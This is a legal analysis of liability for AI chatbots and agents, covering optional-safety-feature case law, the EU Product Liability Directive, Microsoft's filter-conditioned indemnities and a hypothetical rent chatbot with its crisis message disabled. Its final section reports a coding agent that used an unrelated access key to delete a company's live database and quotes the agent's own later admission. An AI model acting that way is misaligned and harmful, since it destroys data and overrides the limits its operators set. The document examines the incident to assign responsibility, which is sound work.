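Luis Liriano, 17, lost his hand and lower forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder in 1993, a week after starting his job. The supermarket had removed a guard that the manufacturer, Hobart, had riveted in place. Hobart had sold the grinder in or before 1961 with no label warning against using it without the guard, and began putting such labels on new grinders in 1962.

*Robinson* ruled out a claim about the grinder's design, but in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998) the New York Court of Appeals held that Hobart could still be liable for failing to warn. The court found that the reasons for not making manufacturers design against later alterations are weaker for warnings. A label costs much less than a new design, and a manufacturer can add one when it learns how customers are altering its product.

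A federal appeals court then upheld the verdict against Hobart, reasoning that a warning can be useful even where the danger is obvious, because people can learn from it that there is a safer way to do the job. A driver can see that a road is steep but may not know, without a sign, that there is a flatter one.

In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) object that this ruling let the jury infer that a label would have prevented the accident, although Liriano could not read English and the grinder had already lost a different warning label. Bowbeer was a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M and Killoran a partner in a law firm. Their criticism of the finding about Liriano himself is fair. The practical burden on Hobart was small, though, because the jury assigned it only 5 per cent of the two companies' liability and the supermarket 95 per cent. A second jury found Liriano responsible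 for a third of the accident.

### The school bus alarm and the rented loader

Sometimes a manufacturer sells a safety feature separately and the customer decides not to buy it. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (New York Court of Appeals, 1999), a colleague reversed a school bus into Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in their employer's yard. The bus maker had offered a reversing alarm, but the employer's president had declined it because the yard's residential neighbours already complained about noise. He told drivers to sound the horn instead.

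The court ruled for the bus maker, and set out three conditions under which a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety feature:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and is actually aware that the feature is available.
2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the feature in the particular uses it has in mind.

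Clifford had worked for the company for more than 30 years and knew its yard, drivers and neighbours much better than the bus maker did. The result can be different when a buyer never made a choice. New York Appellate Digest's *The Defective-Design Cause of Action Against the Sellers of a Truck* (2021) reports a case in which a reversing truck ran over a worker. The worker's employer testified that he hadn't known he could buy an alarm, so an appeals court let the claim against the sellers go ahead.

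The Court of Appeals returned to the test in 2019, in a case over the death of Elias Fasolas, who had rented a small loader with a bucket for two days. A tree about nine feet tall slid past the bucket into the open cab and killed him. The manufacturer, Bobcat, sold a plexiglass door kit for $800 to $1,000 that could have closed the cab, but didn't recommend it for use with the bucket, which was meant for moving soil. The rental company had bought its loaders without the kit, for about $22,000 each. A jury awarded $1 million and put half of the liability on the rental company and half on the two Bobcat defendants.

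In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc*, Chief Judge DiFiore wrote that the Scarangella conditions can apply when the buyer rents the equipment to others, contrary to the lower courts' view. A rental company may know its customers well, and may reduce the risk by choosing whom it rents to and for what. The rental company's staff in this case testified that they asked each customer about the job and refused unsuitable ones. The buyer's control over the product's use is relevant but not decisive. The court ordered a new trial against Bobcat without deciding whether Bobcat had met the conditions.

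Judge Rivera dissented, arguing that the renter was best placed to weigh the risk. She would have excused a manufacturer only if the ultimate user, or someone who controls how the product is used, knew enough to make the decision, and there was no evidence that Fasolas did.

### A chatbot without its crisis message

Suppose the wrapper company also sells a customer support chatbot. When a message suggests that the writer may be suicidal, the chatbot shows a crisis message with a helpline number and an offer to bring in a person. Businesses can turn this message off in the settings. A company that lets rooms to students did so because the message kept appearing when tenants complained that the cold was killing them. One night a tenant who was behind with her rent wrote that she did not want to live any more. The chatbot answered with a link for paying in instalments. She harmed herself that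 night and survived with lasting injuries.

A New York court would first have to accept that a chatbot is a product. If it did, Robinson would not help the wrapper company much, because the company had built the switch itself. The wrapper company's best argument would be that the housing company was in Clifford's position.

The first Scarangella condition requires the buyer to know that the safety feature exists and to know the product thoroughly. The housing company clearly knew about the crisis message, since its manager turned it off. A feature that was off by default would be more like the truck alarm that the employer had never heard of. The manager knew about rent and repairs, but may have assumed that the model would still respond sensibly to a desperate message with the feature off. A wrapper company that wants to rely on this condition should explain beside the switch what the chatbot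 will do when the crisis message is off, preferably with an example.

The second condition depends on who uses the chatbot. If only the housing company's staff used it, and only to look up repair procedures, it would be reasonably safe without a crisis message. A public chatbot that discusses debts with young people at night is a harder case, and one sold as a companion would probably fail the condition.

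The third condition is the most doubtful. The housing company knows its tenants, but it may see only one or two such messages a year. The wrapper company can see how the crisis message works across all its customers, including how often it appears for good reason. The rental company's staff also said they questioned customers in advance, which the housing company can't do with each visitor.

The manager turned off the crisis message because it kept appearing when nobody was in danger, much as the farmer gave up on a shield that kept breaking. Under Hoover, the tenant could argue that the message was badly designed and that a better one would still have been on. The wrapper company would then have to explain why it had offered customers an off switch instead of improving the detection.

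The rules on warnings are hard to apply to the example. The wrapper company can warn the manager when he changes the setting, but the missing warning in Liriano was for the worker at the machine. The tenant is in the worker's position, and she can't see the settings page. A notice in the chat window could tell her that nobody monitors the conversation for emergencies and give her a helpline number, but it would restore much of what the manager had turned off.

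### Where the comparison with machines is weak

Under the New York rules, a manufacturer's duty is measured when the product leaves its hands, but a chatbot running on a wrapper company's servers never leaves that company's hands. Reed-Prentice learned about the holes because its representatives visited the factory, whereas a wrapper company can list the customers who have turned off the crisis message. It can probably also count how often the message would have appeared, although data protection law limits how far it may read the conversations.

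A wrapper company can also act on what it learns, by changing a default for every customer overnight or restricting the switch to chatbots that only staff use. Bobcat could not add doors to loaders it had already sold without getting them back or sending out parts. The court in Fasolas worried that requiring every safety device as standard would make machines too expensive for occasional users. That concern is weaker here because a crisis message that already exists costs almost nothing to leave on, so the only real argument for letting customers turn it off is that false alarms annoy people.

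These differences make it harder for a software company to leave a safety decision to its customer, but the customer's decision still matters. Customers have good reason to expect that a supplier won't override their settings without telling them, and some know things about their users that the supplier can't. For example, a clinic whose staff already answer urgent messages might reasonably replace the standard crisis message with its own.

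### Software under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability directive, expressly includes software among products. Its preamble extends this to software that customers use over the internet and, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

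A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has it developed, or presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and was part of it with the product manufacturer's authorisation or consent. An injured person can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, which then divide it among themselves under national law. If a software supplier is a small or very small business, a company that builds a product with its software can make a binding agreement in advance not to recover losses from it. That could help a small wrapper company whose chatbot ends up in a larger company's product, but not a large model vendor.

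Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn after sale, the needs of its intended users and, for a product meant to prevent harm, any failure to do so. The directive has no equivalent of the conditions in the New York case Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses, under which a seller can avoid design-defect liability when a buyer declines an optional safety feature. A court can still consider the buyer's choice, but the buyer's expectations are not the only ones that count.

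#### Manufacturer's control

Under the old directive, courts mostly judged a product as it was when it first went on sale. Under the new one, they also consider what happens while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control when it adds components or modifications, including software updates, or lets others add them. It also has control while it can still supply updates, as a company that hosts its own product can for as long as it runs the service.

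A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from any of the following, within its control:

- software, including updates and upgrades
- a missing update that was needed to keep the product safe
- a digital service that the product needs in order to work
- a substantial modification.

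The manufacturer keeps its other defences, with one change. It can still argue that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, but this must now have been true for the whole time the product was under its control. A wrapper company that could have discovered a dangerous flaw in its chatbot in the second year can't rely on what was known in the first.

#### Becoming the manufacturer by modification

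Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product safety rules define a substantial modification, that definition applies, so the AI Act's threshold may matter for some products. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing hazard or increases the risk.

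Changing a setting that the manufacturer offers will rarely meet this test, because the manufacturer can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the change, and it consented to the change by building the setting. A customer who uses the setting therefore doesn't normally become the manufacturer, and the original manufacturer stays liable for the product whichever option the customer chooses.

#### National laws

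A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have to adopt by 9 December 2026. In December 2025, Germany's government approved a bill to replace the country's 1989 product liability act. If a country is late, an injured person there can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

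National laws will also differ where the directive permits it. A country may keep existing rules that make companies liable even for defects nobody could have discovered, and national law determines whether an injured person receives money for pain and suffering.

The new rules cover products that first go on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text used "after 9 December", which left products from that day under neither directive until a correction in May 2026. A chatbot already on sale will probably remain under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software, unless a later update changes it enough to make it a new product. It isn't clear whether each new customer of a continuing software service receives a new product, and a court will probably have to decide.

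### Who would pay the tenant

If the chatbot went on the market after that date in a country that has adopted the directive, the wrapper company is its manufacturer. The tenant would argue that anyone who lets a chatbot talk to the public about debts must expect some users to be in distress, and that a chatbot which recognises distress and says nothing is less safe than she was entitled to expect. The wrapper company could answer that nobody expects crisis support from a rent chatbot, and that other customer service software has no such message. That is a serious argument, but the company's decision to include the message weakens it, because the company had evidently seen the risk.

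The wrapper company could not reduce its liability to the injured person by blaming the housing company. Under the directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured person when a defect also caused the damage, and no contract term can limit that liability either. The wrapper company might recover some of the money from the housing company afterwards. But the directive's right of recourse covers only companies liable under it, so the wrapper company would probably need a contract term or a claim under national law.

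The model vendor supplied a component, so it would be liable only if the model itself was defective and made the chatbot defective. Suppose the model would normally have responded to the tenant with concern and a helpline number, but the wrapper company's standing instructions limited it to discussing rent and repairs. The vendor then has a specific defence, because the defect came from the design of the finished product. Its position would be worse if it had advertised the model as able to recognise people in crisis and the model had failed to do so.

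Turning the message off probably does not make the housing company a manufacturer under the directive, but it could become one in two other ways. If the chatbot appears under the housing company's name with no sign of the real maker, a tenant might argue that the company presents itself as the manufacturer. If the company builds the chatbot into a tenant app that it has commissioned, it is the manufacturer of that app and the chatbot is a component, even if tenants get the app free.

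| How the message went missing | Wrapper company under the directive | Housing company under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Its manager used the wrapper company's switch | Manufacturer, liable if the chatbot is defective without the message | Probably not liable |
| Its contractor wrote a script that hides the message | Can probably show that the defect arose later and outside its control | Probably the manufacturer, by substantial modification |
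| It put the chatbot, with the message off, into its own app | Liable as component manufacturer, if the chatbot is defective | Manufacturer of the app |
| An update by the wrapper company broke the message | Manufacturer, and can't argue that the defect arose after sale | Probably not liable |

The case in the second row resembles Robinson, but the injured person fares better. Robinson could not sue his employer, because workers' compensation replaced that claim, and the manufacturer was not liable either. The tenant would have a claim against the housing company if offering the altered chatbot on its website counts as supplying it. It probably does, because the definition covers free supply for use in the course of business.

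If the wrapper company is outside the EU, she could also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. When neither can be found, a distributor is liable if it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. It is uncertain whether a business that only puts a chatbot on its website is a distributor, but a company that buys from a small American supplier should know which company it would name if asked.

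The directive leaves other national claims in place, so the tenant could also sue the housing company for negligence. Most landlords have no duty to watch their tenants' messages for signs of suicide risk, but this company had turned off a feature that did so. That makes the claim easier, and the log would record who turned it off and when. The outcome would depend largely on what the manager understood. If the wrapper company had labelled the switch "reduce interruptions", he could fairly say that he did not know what he was turning off.

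### Proof and the limits of the directive

The tenant has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. The link is the hardest part, because no one can be sure that a helpline number would have changed what she did. If her claim is plausible, the directive lets the court order the companies to disclose their relevant evidence, such as records of how the crisis message performed. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The companies can rebut these presumptions.

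She would have had a better chance of getting evidence than the applicants suing Workday, who could not get rating data from the company because the data belonged to its customers. But the directive only requires defendants to disclose evidence at their disposal, and a wrapper company that deletes conversations after 30 days may have little to disclose.

The court would also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered. The AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI probably wouldn't qualify. The defendants could ask the court to reduce her compensation if she was at fault, and national courts will have to decide whether it makes sense to assign fault to someone in a suicidal crisis, when the missing feature was meant to protect such people. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known,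 about the injury, the defect and the company responsible.

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the directive, although an insurer or heir can take over a person's claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and resulting losses such as medical costs and lost wages. It also covers damage to property not used exclusively for work and the loss of data not used professionally.

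Most of the harm the kitchen-equipment firm's assistant could cause falls outside these limits. The restaurant owner who lost a week's takings over an invented safety certificate suffered a purely financial loss. If the assistant deleted the firm's customer records, the firm would have no claim, because it is a company and the data was professional. A rejected job applicant has no claim for the lost salary either. The directive would apply if the assistant destroyed family photographs that a clerk had stored on the same computer, but not if it destroyed her work spreadsheets.

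### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts are still deciding whether software is a product. In the most important chatbot case so far, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to invented characters on the company's app, Character.AI. In the same month as the lawsuit, Character Technologies announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they write about harming themselves.

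In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia alleged, among other things, that the app did not verify ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had no adequate way to report problems. The judge accepted that the harm may have come from the conversations, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution.

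On this approach, the tenant's claim about the crisis message would concern design, because a switch decided whether she saw it. A complaint that the chatbot's reply was cold would be closer to a complaint about expression. European law has a similar boundary, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. Defendants on both continents will therefore try to argue that a claim concerns what the chatbot wrote, while claimants will argue that it concerns how the company built it.

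The claim against Google is relevant to every model vendor. Character Technologies' founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app. Google argued that it did not design or run the app. Under Florida law, a component supplier can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration caused the defect. The judge found that Garcia had alleged enough for the claim against Google to continue.

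The test based on integration would not reach most vendors, because a company that sells access to a model on standard terms, to thousands of customers it has never met, takes no part in designing their products. The test might reach a vendor whose engineers help a large customer choose the standing instructions and safety settings. That possibility could discourage vendors from giving such help, although a vendor that gives none remains liable for defects in the model itself.

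No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google was responsible. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, along with families who had brought similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. Judge Conway's order remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge that other courts need not follow.

A mid-level New York appeals court later reached the opposite result in a case about social media. Relatives of people killed in a racist shooting in Buffalo had argued that several platforms were defective products because their recommendation systems had fed the gunman extremist material. In July 2025 the court dismissed the claims by three votes to two. The majority relied mainly on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide, and held that it applied even if the platforms were products. Character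 Technologies had not used that defence in its motion to dismiss. The defence suits chatbots less well than social media, because a chatbot's replies, such as the one about paying in instalments, are not written by other users.

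## Content filters and contractual indemnities

An indemnity is a contractual promise by one company to cover another's losses, such as damages it has to pay. Large AI vendors offer business customers an indemnity against copyright claims over what their models produce, often only if the customer leaves certain filters on. Under Microsoft's version, the Customer Copyright Commitment, coverage can depend on a single setting.

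### What Microsoft promises

A language model can reproduce passages from the text it was trained on, and the user may not recognise them. In September 2023, Microsoft told customers they could use the output of its Copilot assistants without worrying about copyright claims, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2023). It later extended this promise to Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft (2024) promised to defend a commercial customer sued over the output and to pay any judgment or settlement, as long as the customer had used the built-in guardrails and filters.

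The binding text is in the Product Terms, Microsoft's standard contract. In the August 2026 version, Microsoft set five conditions:

1. While producing the disputed output, the customer did not disable, evade or interfere with the content filters, the restrictions in the standing instructions or other safety systems.
2. The customer does not use the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe someone's rights.
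3. The customer had the right to use whatever it put into the product, including data used to customise the model.
4. The claim is not about a trademark.
5. If the product has configurable instructions or safety systems, the customer has put in place every safeguard that Microsoft lists on a separate page.

The promise covers only intellectual property claims. It would not help with the invented safety certificate or a rejected job applicant.

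Microsoft changed the fifth condition in August. The July version of its *For Online Services* named Azure OpenAI and referred customers to that service's documentation, while the new wording names no product and applies to everything configurable. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, points out in *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) that the condition applies even to customers who never changed the default settings. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* describes the August edit only as "Minor update for clarity", so a customer who followed the log would probably have missed the change. Microsoft edited the same part of the terms again on 15 November 2026 and described that edit as a clarification too.

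Customers may also be on different versions of the terms, since those in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription apply until it ends. The separate list of safeguards can change during the subscription, generally with six months' notice.

### Which filters must stay on

A version of Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* from before a March 2026 revision required Azure OpenAI customers whose products generate text to include a standing instruction telling the model to avoid copyright infringement. Customers also had to test the product for copied material, deal with any significant copying and keep a report. They had to set two filters to block, one for protected text and one for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions. For code, customers could let matching passages through with a label if they complied with the cited licence.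 Image generators needed no extra safeguards.

The protected-text filter recognises known material such as song lyrics, recipes and some web pages. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, it is on by default, and any customer can turn it off without Microsoft's approval. Any customer can also adjust the sensitivity of the filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, but turning those off needs approval, which Microsoft considers only for customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme.

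Any customer can switch off the filters that matter most for Microsoft's copyright indemnity. Some have legitimate reasons to do so. For example, a publisher that uses a model to edit its own cookbooks needs the model to repeat their text. Microsoft allows this but stops covering the copyright risk when the filters are off.

Someone with the account owner's role in the customer's organisation makes the change, which takes effect immediately in every product that uses that deployment (running copy of the model). Microsoft also lets a developer attach a different filter configuration to a single request, which overrides the general one. A customer can lose cover even with the filter on, because in asynchronous mode text reaches the user while the filter is still checking it, and Microsoft does not cover text that the filter flags afterwards. A customer making a claim has to demonstrate compliance,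 so it needs a record of the settings for the request that produced the passage, and a screenshot of the settings page won't be enough.

It isn't clear how far the first condition goes. Read literally, it removes copyright cover from a customer that has turned off the violence filter with Microsoft's approval, even if the copyright claim has nothing to do with violence. The same reading would apply when an employee uses Microsoft's switch in Copilot Chat to turn off harmful content protection for the rest of a conversation. The list of required safeguards mentions only the protected-material and jailbreak filters, which supports a narrower reading, and courts often interpret an ambiguous standard term against the company that wrote it. But a customer that wants certainty should ask Microsoft to confirm in writing that an approved change leaves its cover intact.

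### GitHub, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, has a filter that compares its suggestions with public code on GitHub. GitHub's indemnity covers companies that set the filter to block matches. GitHub later extended it to companies that allow matches, provided they comply with the licences Copilot cites. An administrator sets the filter for the whole enterprise or lets each organisation within it choose. Developers with a company seat can't change the setting, so they can't lose the company's cover that way. If matches are allowed, though, cover depends on how each developer handles each licence notice, and GitHub records a licence only if it finds one.

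GitHub's Generative AI Services Terms now apply to customers who buy Copilot from GitHub, but the older Copilot terms still apply to purchases made before 5 March 2026. Microsoft deleted its own section on GitHub Copilot in June.

Google's cloud terms in 2025 resembled Microsoft's. They did not cover output if the customer had disregarded, disabled or interfered with the filters, source citations or instructions that Google supplied. OpenAI's exclusion for companies building on its models was wider, because it also applied if the customer's own users had ignored or failed to use a relevant safety feature. A clerk at the kitchen-equipment firm who ignored such a feature could therefore leave the wrapper company without cover. OpenAI also excluded output that someone had modified or combined with other products, and much of a wrapper company's work is of this kind. Anthropic's commercial terms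 did not make cover depend on a particular filter, but excluded claims arising from the customer's modifications or from combining the output with technology that Anthropic had not supplied.

### Uses that vendors forbid or hand back to the customer

Vendors also restrict how customers may use their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. Google's prohibited use policy appeared to ban automated decisions in such areas altogether until December 2024, when Google reworded it to allow them under human supervision. Anthropic requires human review and disclosure for uses such as CV screening, but since September 2025 only where the output reaches consumers, so it is doubtful whether the requirement covers an employer's internal ranking. The firm's automatic rejection of applicants who scored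 below 50 would break OpenAI's rule.

A breach usually leads to suspension. Microsoft's acceptable use policy forbids spam and binds both its customer and everyone who uses the service through that customer. If the firm's assistant emailed thousands of strangers, Microsoft could suspend the wrapper company's account, and all the wrapper company's other customers might lose their assistants. An applicant or an email recipient could complain to Microsoft but could not enforce the policy.

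Microsoft reverses the indemnity for some uses. If a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury or damage to property or the environment, the customer uses it at its own risk and must defend Microsoft against resulting claims and compensate it. This applies even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently, and no cap in the customer's contract limits the amount. A company that builds a chatbot to write to tenants about their debts may not think of it as dangerous, but if a tenant harms herself, Microsoft could argue that the risk of serious injury was always there.

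### A recipe in a newsletter

Suppose the wrapper company built the office assistant on a model it buys through Azure. It turned off the protected-text filter in the deployment that serves all its customers because they complained that drafts stopped halfway, and because Microsoft estimates that each filter check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. This setting doesn't appear on the firm's settings page and is separate from the one the office manager changed because of the boning knives.

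The sales manager asks the assistant for a newsletter that launches a new fryer and includes a recipe. The assistant reproduces two pages of a cookbook almost word for word, and the newsletter goes to 3,000 restaurants. The cookbook's publisher sues the firm, whose name is on the newsletter, for €30,000. The firm copied and distributed the text. Not knowing its source may reduce the damages in some countries, but it generally doesn't make the copying lawful.

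The firm cannot rely on Microsoft's promise because Microsoft made it to its customer, the wrapper company. The firm has only what the wrapper company promised in its own terms. If that is an indemnity limited to one year's fees, and the firm has ten users at €40 each per month, the limit is €4,800. The firm would pay the remaining €25,200 of a €30,000 loss.

The wrapper company can't pass on its €4,800 because the filter was off and it fails the first and fifth conditions. The Commitment also releases customers who meet the conditions from their ordinary duty to defend Microsoft against intellectual property claims over the output. Because the wrapper company doesn't meet them, that duty can still apply, so if the publisher also sued Microsoft, the company might have to pay for Microsoft's defence.

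| Protected-text filter | Wrapper company's promise to the firm | Who probably bears the €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| On, other conditions met | Full indemnity | The wrapper company, which can try to recover it from Microsoft |
| On, other conditions met | None | The firm |
| Off | Full indemnity | The wrapper company |
| Off | Limited to a year's fees | The firm €25,200, the wrapper company €4,800 |
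| Off | None | The firm |

Even in the first row, the wrapper company may not recover its loss from Microsoft. Microsoft promises to defend its customer, the wrapper company, against claims by outsiders, but here the publisher sued the firm. The wrapper company owes the money only because it chose to indemnify the firm. Its case against Microsoft would be simpler if the publisher had sued it directly.

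These terms do not bind the publisher, just as they would not bind the restaurant owner or the injured tenant, so the publisher can sue anyone who is liable under copyright law. The contracts then determine which company bears the cost, provided that company can pay. If the wrapper company goes bankrupt, the firm still owes the publisher the full amount.

A contract can give rights to an outsider but can't normally impose duties on one. Microsoft lets Meta, as a third party, enforce certain terms against customers who use Meta's Llama models through Azure, even if those customers have never dealt with Meta. Copyright owners have no comparable right under the Commitment.

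### GEMA v. OpenAI

If the publisher could sue the model vendor directly, the publisher would depend less on what the firm can afford to pay. A German court has allowed a claim of this kind. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs when asked for them. OpenAI argued, among other things, that users produce the output with their prompts and should be responsible for it.

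On 11 November 2025, the Munich regional court that later ruled against Google's AI summaries largely sided with GEMA. It held OpenAI responsible for the output because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and was answerable for their memorising the lyrics, while the prompts were simple and had not determined the content. The court also held that the lyrics memorised in the models were unlawful copies, which the copyright exception for text and data mining did not permit. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. The judgment was open to appeal and doesn't bind other German courts.

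Applied to the recipe, this reasoning partly favours the firm. The sales manager's prompt was as simple as GEMA's, so the vendor would be responsible for the text in the draft. But the firm then used the text itself by sending 3,000 copies, a kind of use the Munich court did not have to consider. The reasoning would also apply less well if a user had used several prompts to extract a protected text.

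The wrapper company's position is harder to judge. It didn't choose the training data, but it removed the filter that would probably have blocked the recipe. A court could hold both companies responsible. The vendor might then recover its share from the wrapper company under the contract, so the vendor could be liable to the publisher without bearing the cost.

### Whether conditional indemnities give good incentives

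Vendors can defend the conditions much as an insurer defends a clause that requires a burglar alarm. The wrapper company decides whether the filter is on, and it would have little reason to tolerate interrupted drafts if the indemnity applied either way. The testing requirement makes the company look for copied passages when it otherwise might not. The indemnity also gives the vendor a reason to improve the filter, because the vendor pays when the filter is on and misses copied text.

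This argument works for the wrapper company, which can read the conditions and control the settings, but not for the firm, which could not have responded to an incentive attached to a setting it never saw. If the wrapper company offers its customers no indemnity, it keeps most of the benefit of turning the filter off while they bear much of the risk. The vendor could prevent that by requiring companies that resell its models either to tell their customers which copyright filters are off or to give them the indemnity the vendor would have given.

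Other features mainly help the company that writes the terms. If a court reads the first condition literally, a customer can lose all its cover over a filter that had nothing to do with the claim. The customer also has to prove that it met requirements on a page that Microsoft can revise unilaterally. SAMexpert reports that in June 2026 Microsoft removed the sentence in its Product Terms that named Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as covered, and did not mention the removal in its list of changes. Copilot Studio was still covered through the separate page, but that page generally excludes the output of any outside model a customer connects.

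A fairer condition would remove cover only where the disabled filter would probably have caught the passage. Vendors could reasonably object that nobody can rerun the request with certainty, and that disputes over what a filter would have done might cost more than the claims. However, Microsoft could test a disputed passage against its protected-text filter fairly easily, and putting the burden of proof on the customer that turned the filter off would remove much of the difficulty.

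The incentive argument doesn't justify the indemnity for high-risk uses. A customer that must pay even when Microsoft was negligent has a strong reason to be careful, but Microsoft has less reason to be, and only Microsoft can correct a fault in its service. Microsoft may reasonably refuse to insure uses it never designed the service for. Making the customer pay for Microsoft's own mistakes goes further, and a small wrapper company would struggle to negotiate that term away.

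## The PocketOS deletion and approval settings

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. An indemnity settles which company pays, regardless of fault, but the dispute that followed was mostly about fault. Cursor, a wrapper company, had built the coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS was the business user. Railway, the cloud host that stored PocketOS's data, was not involved with the agent, but the design of its service affected the outcome as much as anything the others did.

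### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after the deletion. The agent was working in a test copy of the software when it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It used an access key it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live customer data. Railway's system deleted it after a single request, without asking for confirmation, and the backups in the same volume seemed to be deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds. The newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old.

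The next day, a Saturday, rental staff couldn't find the bookings of customers at the counter. Crane spent the day rebuilding records from payment histories, calendars and emails. By the end of the weekend Railway had found the data. It had kept separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane, according to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. PocketOS and its customers therefore lost a weekend, much less than Crane feared when he wrote his post.

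Crane described the written rules he had given the agent but did not say which approval mode it was running in. Cursor offered three modes that spring, according to a reply in the user forum thread *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*. "Ask Every Time" required approval for every command. "Run in Sandbox", which Cursor recommended, ran commands automatically in an isolated area. "Run Everything", which Cursor advised against, ran commands without asking. Some users also still had an older mode that automatically approved any command on a list.

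A sandbox would probably have blocked a request to Railway unless someone had allowed it. So perhaps PocketOS had chosen "Run Everything", or someone had approved the command without reading it, or an earlier permission covered it, or one of Cursor's safeguards failed. The division of blame between PocketOS and Cursor depends on which of these happened. A commenter at Tom's Hardware guessed that the programmers had set the agent to confirm everything.

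When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such text follows patterns in the training data and the conversation, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Read literally, that rule didn't cover a deletion at a cloud host. Crane concluded that written instructions cannot be the only protection, because nothing forces a model to follow them. The operators of AI Village had the same problem when they told their agents not to email strangers.

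### What the companies said and changed

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that had not worked. He blamed Railway even more, for deleting data without confirmation, issuing keys with unlimited powers and storing backups beside the original data. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a key with full permissions and used an old route into the system that lacked Railway's usual delay. His colleague Mahmoud Abdelwahab conceded in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same instruction directly deleted the volume immediately. Railway now applies the delay to both, and to backups. Abdelwahab added that the off-site copies had existed throughout and the deletion had only made PocketOS's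 backups look unavailable.

Crane wrote that every Railway key had unlimited powers. According to Abdelwahab, customers could limit a key to one workspace, project or environment, but the broadest kind was the easiest to create. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists concern which data a key can reach, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. PocketOS could apparently have kept the key away from its live data, but could not have created one that only managed web addresses.

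Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored. Cursor changed its approval modes a month later, but it hasn't connected the change to the PocketOS deletion.

### Control, knowledge and a fair chance

Philosophers generally consider someone blameworthy for harm only if three conditions are met. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known about the risk or been careless in not knowing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused people who acted under force or in ignorance. The person must also have had a fair chance to act otherwise, a condition the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stressed in the 1960s. People do not have that chance if a warning arrives too late or if they cannot afford the safer option.

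| Company | Control | Knowledge | Fair chance to act otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model vendor | Trained the model, but had no say over the key or the database | Knew that its models sometimes overstepped instructions | Could train against the habit and warn customers, but could not see PocketOS's systems |
| Cursor, wrapper company | Designed the approval modes, their defaults and the agent's standing instructions | Knew of earlier complaints about unwanted deletions | Could have stopped the agent before any irreversible step, so far as software can recognise one |
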